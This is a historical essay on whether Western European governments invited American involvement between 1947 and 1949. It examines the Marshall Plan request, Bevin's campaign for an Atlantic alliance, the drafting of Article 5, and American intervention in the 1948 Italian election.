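The sixteen governments signed their report on 22 September. In the covering letter to Marshall, printed in the Committee of European Economic Co-operation's *General Report* (1947), Bevin called it the programme "which you suggested should be prepared". In a statement preserved by Learning on Screen, a British film-education charity, he also said he was glad that the committee had used the American offer of friendly aid in drafting. According to TIME, officials in Washington found the report too optimistic, though the State Department had warned the Europeans not to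 make their situation look too bad in case Congress took offence.

By then the request had come down to about $22 billion, a quarter of it in loans, according to *April 1948-September 1951*, on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire. In December Truman proposed $17 billion. Congress would not commit to a total and voted the money a year at a time. In all, it appropriated roughly $14 billion, half of what the governments had first wanted.

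Lundestad takes this gap as a sign that the Europeans wanted more American involvement than the Americans were willing to give. The gap is fair evidence of that, but weaker than it looks, because applicants who expect a cut ask for more, and the committee's instructions invited each country to aim high. Still, the $28 billion was not absurd. At the meeting on 28 May, Clayton had proposed that the United States spend $6 billion to $7 billion a year for three years, with up to another $3 billion a year in loans from the World Bank and other lenders. If the loans had run for the same three years, the total would have been between $24 billion and $30 billion. Kennan recalled in a 1950s interview (George C. Marshall Foundation, *Interview with George F. Kennan*, 2014) that his staff started from a figure of about $16 billion.

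American officials had no agreed estimate of what Europe needed. They were surer about what Congress would vote for and what American farms and factories could spare. On 22 June, three weeks before the Paris conference opened, Truman had appointed the President's Committee on Foreign Aid to advise him on how much the country could safely and wisely afford. The committee published its findings in November as *European Recovery and American Aid* (1947). According to the State Department's *The Washington conversations on European economic cooperation*, other committees inside the government reviewed the Paris report and drew up the programme that went to Congress. The Americans decided the amount of aid, though the Europeans had made the request and supplied much of the data.

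### Was the invitation solicited?

If American officials wanted a European request, wrote the speech that called for one and edited the result, the request may reflect Washington's wishes more than Europe's, which is a problem for Lundestad's thesis. The American role was even clearer a few months before the Harvard speech, in early March 1947, when the Greek government formally appealed for American help in a note that State Department officials had helped to draft. In May, Kennan wanted the Europeans to share the blame if the plan failed, which also suggests that European authorship was partly a matter of presentation.

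Kennan did want more than a façade of European initiative. In the autumn of 1947 he warned in the State Department's *Résumé of World Situation* that the United States could not go on carrying so much of the burden of opposing communism and had to persuade others to take up more of it. A Europe that merely signed American drafts would not have relieved that burden. But this supports the complaint that the European request for aid was part of an American strategy.

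The loans of 1945 and 1946 are the best evidence that Britain and France wanted American aid without being prompted. Both asked for dollars when no American official was looking for a European initiative, and both asked for more than they got. There is no good reason to think they had stopped wanting dollars by June 1947, when their reserves were lower. A government that responds to an offer may want the money just as much as one that asks unprompted. Marshall's speech also did not oblige anyone to reply. Bevin, Bidault and the governments that came to Paris chose to treat a few vague sentences in it as an offer, and Clayton's remarks in London show how little Washington had planned at the time.

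The objection is much stronger when applied to the form of the request. In 1945 and 1946 each government had asked for aid separately. The joint programme, the lasting organisation and the promises about trade came largely from the American side, and several governments accepted them reluctantly. Some Europeans, including Monnet, wanted closer cooperation for their own reasons, but even he thought the Americans were going too fast. Western European governments therefore invited American money, but largely on terms the Americans wrote. The delegates had more room to negotiate than Herbert Bundy, whose bank manager brought the forms already filled in. They had their own experts and two months to argue, though they knew which answers would secure the aid.

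The documents behind this account are not equally reliable. The final report is poor evidence of what the sixteen governments wanted, because they wrote it to please Congress. Bevin's public thanks for friendly aid are no better as evidence. Even secret telegrams can mislead. Caffery's report of the French commitment is an American's account of what the British said the French had promised, and the British had an interest in making the French sound committed. American records are also fuller and more accessible than most of the others, which tends to make European ministers seem to be reacting to Washington.

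Letters that delegates sent to their own governments are more trustworthy on this point. Boland had no reason to exaggerate Europe's distress to Dublin, and he wrote that the delegates were close to desperation. He thought Europe faced economic collapse and social revolution without aid on the scale of the Marshall Plan. His complaint about American bullying comes from the same letter, so he evidently saw no contradiction between wanting the money badly and resenting how the Americans gave it.

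Letters like his can show that a government asked, what it asked for, and often what it disliked about the answer, but they can't show what it would have chosen if another country had been able to lend on the same scale, because in 1947 no other country could. They also record the views of ministers and officials, a very small part of the 200 million or so people on whose behalf they were asking.

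## How European governments sought a military guarantee

Bevin began asking the United States for a military commitment in December 1947, when Washington had not offered one, and American officials put him off for most of the next three months. His requests are therefore better evidence for Lundestad's thesis than the requests for Marshall aid, which followed a speech inviting them. They also show how far a government seeking protection may go to make a danger look urgent.

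### Bevin's first approaches

In December 1947 a meeting of foreign ministers in London ended without agreement on Germany. Bevin gave Marshall dinner that evening and told him that only a union in Western Europe, formal or informal, with American backing could save the West. Theodore Achilles, the State Department official who later drafted much of the North Atlantic Treaty, told this story in a 1972 interview on the website of ADST, an American oral history archive for diplomats. Achilles had heard it second-hand, but Lovett quoted much the same words to a group of ambassadors in July 1948, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the First Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948).

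Marshall liked the idea of a union but thought all its members should be European and the United States should send supplies. He was still trying to get his recovery programme through Congress. John Hickerson, who ran the State Department's European office, thought supplies would not be enough. Achilles remembered him coming in on New Year's Eve, "well mellowed" by punch, and announcing that they had to quickly negotiate a peacetime alliance with Western Europe. An alliance therefore had an American advocate before Bevin made any formal request. But Hickerson had just come home from the London meeting, and Marshall would not sign the encouraging reply to Bevin that Hickerson drafted in January.

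Bevin explained his plan to Marshall in mid-January and to the House of Commons on 22 January. He wanted to begin with treaties between Britain, France and the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg), modelled on the Treaty of Dunkirk, which Britain and France had signed in 1947 as a precaution against Germany. Five days after the speech, the British ambassador told the Americans that Bevin thought nobody could rely on these treaties in a crisis without an assurance of American support (Inverchapel, 1948, *The British Ambassador (Inverchapel) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). Bevin accepted that Washington might be unable to promise troops for the continent. He hoped it would join Britain in a general commitment to go to war with an aggressor, and he offered to send diplomats and officers for secret talks the following week.

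According to the same letter, the British government could not say what its forces would do on the continent in a war. Sooner or later it would have to admit this or refuse to discuss it, and Bevin expected trouble either way. Folly (2012) explains in *Protecting the Northern flank, or keeping the Cold War out of Scandinavia?* that the British chiefs of staff believed they could defend Britain only if they lost none of its strength in defending Western Europe. In early February 1948 they confirmed that they would send no forces there. Bevin was asking the Americans for the kind of assurance that Britain would not give the French and Belgians.

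His officials were also considering how to persuade Washington. On 29 January the Foreign Office's Russia Committee, which followed Soviet policy, agreed that the State Department "must therefore be made to realise" that prompt Marshall aid would not be enough to check the Russians (LSE, *Memorandum Russia Committee meeting*, 1948).

Lovett gave the American answer on 7 February. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Hickerson, 1948) records that he went through the ambassador's latest letter paragraph by paragraph. He warned that Congress was considering the recovery programme as a purely economic measure and might reject it if news broke of a request for military commitments. Washington also had only a general summary of what Bevin wanted. "You are in effect asking us to pour concrete before we see the blueprints," Lovett said. He corrected the ambassador's claim that Marshall had approved the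 proposed treaties, since Marshall had endorsed only the general idea of a union. He said the initiative must stay in Europe, as it had with the recovery programme.

Four days later a Labour member, William Warbey, asked Bevin in the Commons whether he accepted Marshall's description of his plan as a Western European defence pact. Bevin replied that he had not read any such statement and that the American government's attitude to a Western defence pact was "the very opposite" (Hansard (1948)). Given Lovett's answer, this was a fair account of the American position, but Bevin's reply did not reveal that he was trying to change it.

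### Who should move first

The letter Lovett was answering described a vicious circle. Bevin doubted that he could make a Western European union work without an American promise of security, and the Americans would not discuss one until the union existed.

Both sides had good reasons to wait. A Dutch or Belgian minister could see that a treaty among five weak countries would leave them weak, and might annoy Moscow without giving them any means to resist it. American officials thought an early promise would remove the pressure on Europeans to arm and cooperate, and they also needed something to show Congress. Achilles recalled their standard reply as "First show us what you are prepared to do for yourselves".

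Washington found it easier to discuss a guarantee against Germany than one against the Soviet Union. In March 1948 the State Department was willing to look for a formula under which it would consult France, Britain and other allies if Germany threatened them or broke its disarmament terms, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian (1948). This was useful to the French, but it promised only consultation, and by then Germany was not their most pressing worry.

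### Prague, Oslo and an Atlantic pact

On 25 and 26 February, just after the Communists took power in Prague, Bevin told the American ambassador in London that the next six to eight weeks would be crucial. He asked for defence talks in Washington that would include France and the Benelux countries, but got no direct answer. On 4 March Bidault wrote to Marshall appealing for closer political cooperation between Europe and America and, as soon as possible, military cooperation.

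The Norwegian foreign minister, Halvard Lange, gave Bevin another opening. On 8 March Lange told the British and American ambassadors in Oslo that, according to three sources, the Soviet Union might soon demand a pact with Norway. His government would refuse, but it wanted to know what help it could expect if the Soviets attacked. The American ambassador said he could not discuss the matter.

Bevin's response reached the State Department on 11 March as an aide-mémoire, a written summary of a government's views. He warned that if Norway gave way, Russia would appear on the Atlantic and the whole Scandinavian system would collapse. He proposed three security systems: the Brussels group, whose treaty was almost ready, with American backing; an Atlantic pact, with closer American involvement; and a Mediterranean arrangement, mainly concerning Italy (Office of the Historian, *The British Embassy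 to the Department of State*, 1948). For the Atlantic pact, he suggested the United States, Britain, Canada, Ireland, Iceland, Norway, Denmark, Portugal and France, with Spain to follow once it was a democracy. The alternative, he wrote, was "to repeat our experience with Hitler". Marshall replied the next day that the United States was ready to begin talks at once on an Atlantic security system.

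Folly found no sign in the Foreign Office files that officials expected a Soviet move against Norway, and they soon decided the rumours were unfounded. The State Department was even calmer, and at first did not seem to think Lange needed an answer. In Folly's account, Bevin saw an opportunity to get the American commitment he had wanted since before the Prague coup. Lange's question also worried the British because the honest answer was that neither Britain nor the United States had any plan to defend Norway. When Bevin met Lange in Paris on 15 March, he told him talks on Atlantic security would start soon and then lectured him on rooting out Communist subversion. Folly thinks the lecture was partly a way of avoiding awkward questions, although Bevin did worry about subversion.

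This is convincing about Bevin's tactics, though he may still have been sincerely alarmed about the Soviet Union. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, wrote gravely to Commonwealth leaders that week. He also approved Bevin's telegram of 10 March, on which the embassy based the aide-mémoire (LSE's *Telegram from the Foreign Office, London, to the British Embassy in Washington* (1948)). But the telegram is weak evidence of private alarm, because Bevin wrote it for the embassy to use with the Americans.

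It is harder to know how much Norway mattered to Marshall. The Prague coup two weeks earlier and Bidault's appeal a week earlier had already given him reasons to act. The form of Bevin's proposal may also have mattered more than the alarm over Norway. In January Bevin had asked the Americans to back a European union, but in March he offered them a pact covering the sea routes to their own continent. That July, Lovett told the allies that having a mainly Atlantic group made "a tremendous difference" to what the United States could promise.

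### The Brussels Treaty and the Pentagon talks

The five European governments signed the Brussels Treaty on 17 March. Each promised to give any member that came under armed attack in Europe "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". Bevin had first planned separate pacts against Germany. Hickerson suggested a single collective treaty like the Rio Treaty of 1947, in which the American republics had agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Achilles said that Bevin "bought the idea". Folly is less sure that Hickerson's advice was decisive, because after the Prague coup a treaty aimed at Germany would have seemed irrelevant anyway.

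The Brussels Treaty was also a response to the American demand for proof of European effort. A French biographical page on Bidault from the Département des Alpes-Maritimes says that a European military alliance was one of Washington's conditions and that the five signatories formed the pact for this reason. On the day of the signing, Bevin and Bidault told Marshall that they were ready to discuss the next step with him. Achilles summed up their message, surely in his own words, as "For God's sake, do something quick".

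Five days later American, British and Canadian officials began secret talks in the Pentagon. The French were not invited and did not know about the talks. The Soviet government probably knew, because the British diplomat Donald Maclean was one of its spies. Achilles thought Moscow must have been getting daily reports.

After about two weeks the officials recommended a North Atlantic security pact. Achilles said that they had secretly agreed there would be a treaty, and that he had a draft in his safe. According to Folly, the Americans insisted that the paper was only a State Department working document, and a long argument inside the administration followed. Folly's version fits the next few months better. Achilles knew what he and Hickerson wanted, but they could not commit the president or the Senate.

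In *Joint Message From the British Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs (Bevin)*, Bevin and Bidault (1948) appealed to Marshall again on 17 April, saying that Western Europe "at present cannot stand alone" and that the United States should at least begin the conversations it had agreed to in March. They wrote as if nothing had yet begun, but Bevin knew that his own officials had already spent a fortnight in secret talks. Bidault made the request sincerely, but with much less information than Bevin.

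Meanwhile the Brussels governments tried to meet the American demand for self-help. Their defence ministers and chiefs of staff met in London on 30 April (CVCE, *Summary Record of Conference of Five Defence Ministers and Chiefs of Staff*, 1948), and in September they set up a joint military organisation under the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery. His orders were to hold the Rhine, but according to Achilles he told London that with the forces available he might hold the tip of Brittany for three days.

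### Doubters in Washington

Kennan, who had helped shape the Marshall Plan, opposed the alliance. He thought that a preoccupation with military matters would harm economic recovery and the search for a peaceful settlement, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). In July 1948 he told the allies that the United States wanted a Europe that could eventually unite, including the countries then under Soviet control. He said they should not concentrate only on the military danger, which he hoped would lessen with time. He and Bohlen did not believe that Moscow had a programme of aggression, and thought war was more likely to arise from a situation from which neither side could withdraw.

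The allied negotiators accepted much of that analysis. Their joint paper of 9 September 1948, *Washington Exploratory Conversations on Security*, found no evidence that the Soviet government was planning an armed attack. It listed accident, miscalculation and fear among the Soviet leaders as possible causes of war. A pact was meant partly to deter an attack and partly to reassure people who feared that the Soviet army would overrun them before help arrived.

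Bohlen's main doubt was about the Senate, which he thought would never approve a military alliance. He preferred a large programme of arms aid. If there had to be an agreement, he favoured one between the United States and Canada as one group and the Brussels countries as another. Achilles's recollections tend to favour his own side. He claimed that Hickerson persuaded Lovett to have Bohlen moved to Paris. This can't have happened as quickly as he implied, since Bohlen was still counselor of the State Department in February 1949 and was helping to negotiate Article 5 with the senators. Achilles also said that Kennan had almost nothing to do with the negotiations, though the minutes record Kennan speaking at length at a meeting Achilles attended.

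Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had the most power to stop a treaty, because ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate. In the spring of 1948 Lovett asked him about having Truman declare that he was ready to negotiate an alliance. Vandenberg refused, asking why Truman should get all the credit in an election year. He proposed instead that the Senate ask the president to pursue such arrangements, and on 11 June the Senate passed the Vandenberg Resolution by a large majority. The resolution supported American association with regional defence groups, but only through "constitutional process" and only if the members helped themselves and each other.

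On 23 April 1948, Kennan sent the National Security Council a State Department outline of a possible pact (Kennan, 1948, *The Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Kennan) to the Executive Secretary*). Under the outline, an attack on one member would count as an attack on all, as in the Rio Treaty. But each member would decide for itself whether an attack had occurred and, until the allies agreed on joint measures, how to respond. The Americans had settled on this combination more than two months before they began negotiating with the Europeans as a group.

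### The wording of Article 5

Formal talks between Lovett and representatives of Canada and the Brussels countries opened in Washington on 6 July 1948. Lovett began by telling them that the United States did not contemplate any kind of guarantee. Three days later he asked the French ambassador, Henri Bonnet, what obligation he had in mind. Bonnet answered that members of pacts of this kind usually regarded an armed attack on any of them as an attack on all. Lovett replied that under the American constitution such an attack could not automatically bring the country into war, because Congress would have to decide first.

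Lester Pearson, the senior official in Canada's foreign ministry, tried to bring them together. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948) record his argument that the Rio Treaty already solved the problem. The treaty used the words Bonnet wanted, but it required only "assistance", which need not mean a declaration of war, and it let each country judge for itself whether an attack had taken place. Lovett called this a starting point but objected that the Latin American countries could at least supply raw materials in a war, whereas the Europeans would need supplies from the United States. At the end of the meeting, the Belgian ambassador said he still had no clear picture of what the two North American countries were prepared to join.

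By Christmas the negotiators had agreed on nearly all the articles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the International Working Group to the Ambassadors’ Committee* (1948). Their draft of Article 5 required members to take "forthwith" whatever military or other action might be necessary. Bevin was pleased with the draft but noticed that the treaty would come into force once a majority of the signatories had ratified it, possibly without the United States. He called this "a ridiculous situation" in a telegram printed in *Negotiation and signature of the North Atlantic Treaty*, a collection of British documents. If the clause stayed, he wrote, the Brussels countries would have to wait until the United States and Canada had ratified. The final text required American ratification.

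Dean Acheson, who succeeded Marshall in January 1949, then showed the draft to Vandenberg and to Tom Connally, the Democrat who had taken over the committee. On 5 February Vandenberg said he wanted to remove "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". He objected to the last phrase because it left unclear who would decide what was necessary. Connally feared any suggestion of an automatic declaration of war and thought the United States should insist on safeguards because it was giving so much. Bohlen answered that the treaty could not work unless all the parties joined willingly. These exchanges are in the Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949).

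The Europeans were unhappy about the changes, and Achilles admitted that their fears "had considerable justification". The Americans replied that there would be no commitment at all unless the Senate accepted the treaty. The N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Undertakings in Atlantic Pact* cites unnamed informants who said that Acheson assured the ambassadors on 19 February that the United States would sign a pact "with teeth in it". The final wording gave Vandenberg a phrase that left the decision to each member, but it also restored "forthwith" and mentioned armed force, as the Europeans wanted.

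| Text | What members owe an ally under attack | Who decides how much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels Treaty, March 1948 | All the military and other aid in their power | Not stated |
| Draft of December 1948 | Military or other action "as may be necessary", taken "forthwith" | Not stated |
| Vandenberg's preference, February 1949 | Help, with no mention of speed or military means | Not stated |
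| North Atlantic Treaty, April 1949 | Action "including the use of armed force", taken "forthwith" | Each member, since it takes "such action as it deems necessary" |

A member could therefore respond to an invasion of France by sending only supplies and claim to have met its obligation. No European government thought this likely, but they had wanted the treaty to rule it out. When hostile senators questioned him that spring, Acheson repeatedly said that the United States would take the action "it deemed necessary". The Senate approved the treaty in July with 82 votes in favour.

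European governments had more success in widening the treaty's coverage. France insisted on including Italy, which Bevin considered a military liability. The Americans were easier to persuade about Italy than about an automatic commitment to go to war, and as early as January the British embassy had expected American support for including Italy to grow. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the Fifteenth Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1949) record that the British gave up their opposition, and that Acheson reported that Truman had agreed, though some senators were making difficulties. France also got Algeria included in the area covered by Article 5, after Canada had opposed this and Bevin had told his ambassador to do the same.

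### A commander, more divisions and German soldiers

The treaty promised help without saying who would plan it or where the troops would come from. The North Atlantic Council first met in September 1949 and created five regional planning groups (*Final Communiqué*, 1949). European governments wanted the United States as a full member of the groups that covered their own territory, because it would find it harder to stay out of a war if its officers had helped write the plans. Washington took full membership only in the groups for North America and the North Atlantic Ocean, and agreed to take part in the European groups' planning as appropriate.

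American planners did not intend to fight in the front line. Under the strategy Foot (1984) describes in *The American Origins of NATO*, European armies would meet an invasion, while the United States would threaten an atomic offensive and a full mobilisation that would make it impossible for the invader to stay. This offered little reassurance to a French or Dutch government, because it meant liberation only after another occupation.

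The Korean War changed American policy within months. In the summer of 1950 the French government asked for more American and British troops on the continent and for a joint command. In September Acheson offered additional divisions and an American supreme commander, but only if the allies also accepted West German soldiers. The Pentagon had pressed for this condition because it saw no way to defend Western Europe without German manpower. The condition was very hard for France to accept five years after the end of the German occupation.

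The French refused at first. In October their prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would absorb small German units, so that Germany would have no separate army or general staff. At Brussels in December, the allies accepted a German contribution in principle and asked Truman to name Eisenhower as commander. Truman did so straight away, without waiting for German troops. The Senate debated for three months whether the president could send troops to Europe in peacetime before it endorsed the four extra divisions in April 1951. The first West German volunteers entered service in November 1955.

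Foot describes the same bargain from the European side. The Europeans, and the French above all, would accept a German army only if more American troops stood on the border between the two Germanies. The Americans sent the troops first and waited almost five years for the German army they wanted in return. They would not have agreed to that timetable if they could simply have dictated terms.

The extra divisions also gave Europeans much of what they had failed to get in Article 5. The allied negotiators had observed in September 1948 that an attack on American forces in Europe would bring the United States "immediately and directly into war". Congress could debate what action was necessary after an invasion of Belgium, but it would have much less room to do so once a Soviet army was fighting several American divisions in Germany.

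### Did the requests change American policy?

Foot thinks that European influence was real "but never decisive". In his account, the Truman administration wanted above all to avoid being drawn into a third European war. It saw the treaty as a cheap way to steady the Europeans while they united and built up their own defences, and it hoped to start reducing its commitments when Marshall aid ended in 1952. The Office of the Historian's *Report by the Policy Planning Staff* shows that Kennan's staff was working on the shape of a future Western Europe in February 1948, and that its stated test was what would best suit American interests. On this reading, Bevin and Bidault got Washington to act sooner on something it would have wanted anyway.

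This is largely right about the text of Article 5. The outline of April 1948 already contained the main elements of the final clause, and the Europeans added only a few words in months of argument. When the French insisted on a fifty-year treaty, Achilles and his colleagues told them that they did not care whether France signed. They could say this because they knew how much the French government feared that the United States would not sign.

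But Foot's argument does not explain why Washington chose to join an alliance when it could have pursued a united and self-reliant Europe in other ways. Marshall at first wanted a purely European union with American supplies, Bohlen wanted arms aid, and Kennan wanted less emphasis on military matters. All three were among the most influential people in American foreign policy, and Hickerson was junior to them. The European appeals gave him an argument he could not have supplied himself, which was that the Europeans did not feel safe with supplies alone and would not organise on that basis. If Bevin and Bidault had said they would be content with weapons, it is hard to see how Hickerson would have won.

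European governments wanted American soldiers in the front line throughout 1948 and 1949 but got very little. They got the soldiers within a year of the North Korean invasion in June 1950. The invasion explains most of the timing, because the Americans' estimate of the danger had changed more than the Europeans' wishes. The allies still affected the terms. Acheson had presented the divisions, the commander and the German soldiers as a single package, and French resistance separated them.

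## Who spoke for Europe: governments, parties and publics

Ministers and diplomats made almost all the requests for American help between 1945 and 1950. Bevin had a large majority in the House of Commons, while Bidault and the Italian prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, faced parliaments in which Communists held many seats. The Greek government was fighting a civil war, and western Germany had no government of its own until 1949. Whether these officials could consent for their countries depends on who had chosen them and how much the United States had influenced the choice.

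### Polls and parliaments

Lundestad cited opinion polls as well as diplomatic telegrams. In Britain, 70 per cent of those asked supported the American loan of 1946 and 17 per cent opposed it. In a French poll from the same period, 47 per cent preferred American influence and 23 per cent preferred Soviet influence. In the American zone of Germany in October 1947, 63 per cent trusted the United States to treat Germany fairly, while 45 per cent trusted Britain, 4 per cent trusted France and 0 per cent trusted the Soviet Union. In Norway in 1948, hardly anyone wanted to side with the Soviet Union.

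These figures make it very unlikely that Western Europeans saw the Americans as they saw the Russians, but they are weaker evidence of consent. About 30 per cent of the French respondents chose neither side or had no opinion, so the Americans had a plurality in France, not a majority. A choice between two great powers is also poor evidence of the views of people who hoped for a "third force", a Western Europe strong enough to stand apart from both. The British were judging a loan that their government had already negotiated. And the polls cover only a few countries.

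Another problem with the German survey is that the American occupation authorities conducted it. The French result shows that Germans were willing to criticize an occupying power, but they may have been less willing to criticize the Americans in an American survey.

Votes in parliament are better evidence. The members had a text in front of them, and their constituents could later throw them out.

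| Country | Communist share of the vote | Lower house or single chamber on the North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.4% (1945) | 333 to 6 |
| Norway | 12% (1945) | 130 to 13 |
| France | 28% (November 1946) | 395 to 189 |
| Italy | 19% (1946); 31% on a joint list with the Socialists (1948) | 342 to 170 |

In France and Italy, about a third of the members of parliament who voted opposed the alliance. They spoke for millions of people, many of them industrial workers, who had backed the Communists partly because of their role in the wartime resistance. The Communist Party was the largest party in France. In Italy, the Communists and Socialists together won more votes in 1946 than the Christian Democrats (William Blum, *Italy, 1947-1948*).

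Voters could support the Communists and still want American money. In July 1947 Marshall told his embassy in London that Italian opinion was "thoroughly behind" the recovery plan, and that even the Italian Communists had found it expedient to endorse it with conditions. His telegram, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1947), was meant to correct a British impression that Italy needed pushing, so he had a reason to stress Italian enthusiasm. Still, a party that disliked American influence would probably not have endorsed the plan if its own voters had opposed it. The Italian and French Communist parties both turned against the plan that autumn, after Moscow criticised them for being too accommodating.

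### Paris and Rome in May 1947

Communists sat in the French and Italian cabinets until May 1947, when both prime ministers removed them within a few weeks of each other. The timing has long made people suspect American involvement.

The immediate cause of the Communist ministers' dismissal in France was a dispute about pay. The Socialist prime minister, Paul Ramadier, was holding wages down. Workers at the Renault car factory went on strike in late April, and the Communists came round to supporting them. On 4 May Communist deputies, including ministers, voted against their own government, and Ramadier dismissed the ministers.

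According to an Associated Press report, printed in New Zealand in the Press Association's *Government of France*, the Americans played a part in this. An unnamed "high source" said Ambassador Caffery had let the non-Communist parties know that Washington would be sympathetic to requests for help if the Socialists led a coalition against the Communists. French officials said they most urgently needed wheat to maintain the bread ration. The report relies on one anonymous source and came out when Ramadier was already filling the empty posts, so it doesn't show that Caffery's hint came first.

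The quarrel certainly began before the hint. In late January Bidault had complained to Caffery that the Communist ministers were fighting the others "at every step" and that the government would not last long unless Moscow gave them different orders. He wanted Caffery's help and may have exaggerated. But a coalition whose members were at odds within days of taking office could easily have broken up over wages by May without foreign encouragement. The prospect of American wheat probably made the break less frightening.

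The American role in Italy is much better documented. De Gasperi visited Washington in January 1947, and Platt (1978) describes him stressing to Truman and his secretary of state that Italy was in desperate economic trouble and that he was determined to fight Communist influence in his own government. He needed American money to do it. De Gasperi resigned on 13 May to form a new cabinet. On 20 May, while the parties were still bargaining, Marshall (1947) sent Rome a list of what the United States would do for a government without Communists (*The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Italy*).

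The list included a public pledge of support, a commercial treaty, the return of seized Italian ships and other assets, cheap surplus military equipment, and faster release of a $100 million loan. Marshall had outlined it to the Italian ambassador four days earlier. He now told James Dunn, the American ambassador in Rome, that he could use it in talks with De Gasperi about forming the government. Marshall wrote that much the same would apply if the Communists kept only a minimal role. At the end of the month De Gasperi formed a cabinet without the Communists or their main allies, Nenni's Socialists.

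So the Americans offered De Gasperi a reward for forming a particular kind of government. He had wanted the same kind since at least January, and had told the Americans that it would cost money. The elected assembly gave the new cabinet its confidence. No party has a right to sit in a cabinet, and the Communists in both countries kept their seats in parliament, their newspapers and their trade unions. In 1948 the Americans went from trying to influence how politicians used their mandates to trying to influence the voters.

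### The Italian election of April 1948

On 18 April 1948, Italians were due to elect their first parliament under the new republican constitution. Palmiro Togliatti's Communists and Pietro Nenni's Socialists ran together as the Popular Democratic Front, usually called the Popular Front. A smaller group of Socialists under Giuseppe Saragat had broken away in January 1947 because they opposed working with the Communists.

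In late January the State Department heard that the Pope was pessimistic about the election and asked its ambassador for his opinion. Dunn (1948) replied on 7 February, in *The Ambassador in Italy (Dunn) to the Secretary of State*, that no observer he knew expected the left to win less than 30 per cent, and that most estimates were around 40 per cent. He thought this extremely dangerous because he expected the Communists to end up running any coalition they rejoined. He also reported that the vast majority of Italians were grateful for American help and wanted more.

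If Dunn was right about Italian opinion, it is not obvious why he thought the United States had to do so much to protect it. He wanted enough wheat to prevent any cut in the bread ration before polling day, military equipment for keeping order, and help for groups friendly to the West. He also wanted a declaration from Truman or Marshall that would reach every Italian. He said this was necessary because the Communists had the best organisation in the country and "unlimited funds", and were telling voters that they could have both American aid and good relations with Moscow.

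On 8 March the new National Security Council, which coordinated the work of the armed forces, diplomats and intelligence agencies, recommended in a paper that the United States oppose the Communists "by all feasible means". The paper also proposed money and weapons for an anti-Communist underground if the Popular Front won. Its title, as quoted in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's comments (1948), referred to Communists joining the Italian government "by Legal Means". American officials were therefore preparing to resist an outcome they thought Italians might choose by voting. The historian Thomas Boghardt describes what followed the recommendation in the Wilson Center's *By All Feasible Means*.

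A week later reporters asked the State Department's press officer, Michael McDermott, about a story in the *New York Times* that Washington would announce an end to aid if the Communists won. McDermott said the government had made no such decision. He added that the Italian Communists did not want Marshall aid, so if they won "there would be no further question of assistance from the United States". When the reporters told him he had just confirmed the story, he insisted that he was only answering a question.

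Italian papers printed whichever half suited them. According to Dunn, one headline was "America Will Suspend All Aid If Communists Win In Italy". The Communist paper *Unità* reported that the State Department had denied any plan to cut off aid. De Gasperi's foreign minister, Carlo Sforza, thought the United States needed to give Italian voters a clearer warning. He suggested wording for a new American declaration that it would "reluctantly have to withdraw assistance" from a Communist Italy.

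Sforza's draft probably reached Washington too late to matter, because Dunn forwarded it on 19 March and Marshall made the threat in a speech in California the same day. The conservative Roman paper *Tempo* then warned its readers that if they voted the wrong way, Italian Communists would get no American visas and the end of aid would bring "economic catastrophe". *Unità* called this blackmail and said the Communist Party had never opposed American aid, only political and economic conditions that damaged Italian independence. It also said the aid was really for the Christian Democrats. Dunn reported all of this to Washington.

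The United States also sent money secretly. Mark Wyatt, who worked on Italy for the CIA, said in an interview kept by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, that he and his colleagues delivered "bags of money" to Italian politicians. They had no training in covert action and were going beyond their charter. His interviewer credited De Gasperi with getting the Americans to pay other parties as well as his own. Nobody has established the total, and published estimates start at about $1 million.

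Attlee's government in Britain also tried to win votes for the Christian Democrats, according to an article published by LSE (2018). Britain by then had much less influence in Italy than the United States did, but the Labour Party had connections in the Italian labour movement, and the Communists could not win without the Socialists. The Vatican mobilised Catholics through parish committees, large numbers of Italian Americans wrote to their relatives, and the United States, Britain and France proposed returning the disputed city of Trieste to Italy.

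According to *Shots from a Luce Cannon*, a draft history written for the US Defense Department, De Gasperi at first refused American shipments of military equipment because the Communists would use them for propaganda. He gave way, and small-arms ammunition began to arrive quietly through Germany in early April.

American army intelligence went further than De Gasperi probably knew. On 24 March an officer from the Pentagon met Colonel John Willems, the military attaché in Rome, in Frankfurt and gave him a memorandum about what to do if the Communists took over. The memorandum is missing, but Boghardt concludes from Willems's reply that it proposed supporting an Italian military coup. Senior officials at the embassy thought this might start a civil war, or even a world war, but did not want to rule it out as a last resort. Willems approached several top Italian officers, who by early April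 no longer expected a Popular Front victory and were more interested in whether the Americans would help against a Communist rising or an invasion from Yugoslavia.

On 18 April the Christian Democrats won 48.5 per cent of the vote and a majority of seats in the Chamber of Deputies. The Popular Front won 31 per cent, close to the bottom of the range Dunn had reported in February. De Gasperi's party and its smaller allies together had about 62 per cent.

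### Did the intervention change the result?

American officials generally thought the intervention in the Italian election worked. A 1954 National Security Council paper, printed by the State Department, gave American economic aid and "firm moral" support part of the credit. Blum, who strongly disapproves of the intervention, also thinks it worked, though he gives more weight to the open campaign than to the secret money. He argues that the Americans turned the election into a choice between the American and Soviet ways of life, when many people on the left thought of themselves as neither American nor Russian.

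Mistry (2016), in *Re-thinking American intervention in the 1948 Italian election*, is more sceptical about the whole debate. He describes an improvised and rather incoherent American effort, which Italians influenced as it went along. The election result created a "perception of success" that hid the campaign's problems and shaped later American operations. In an earlier article, *The case for political warfare*, he gives Dunn a large part in creating that impression. This is a good reason to discount the officials' own claims, since they had an incentive to think their work had saved Italy.

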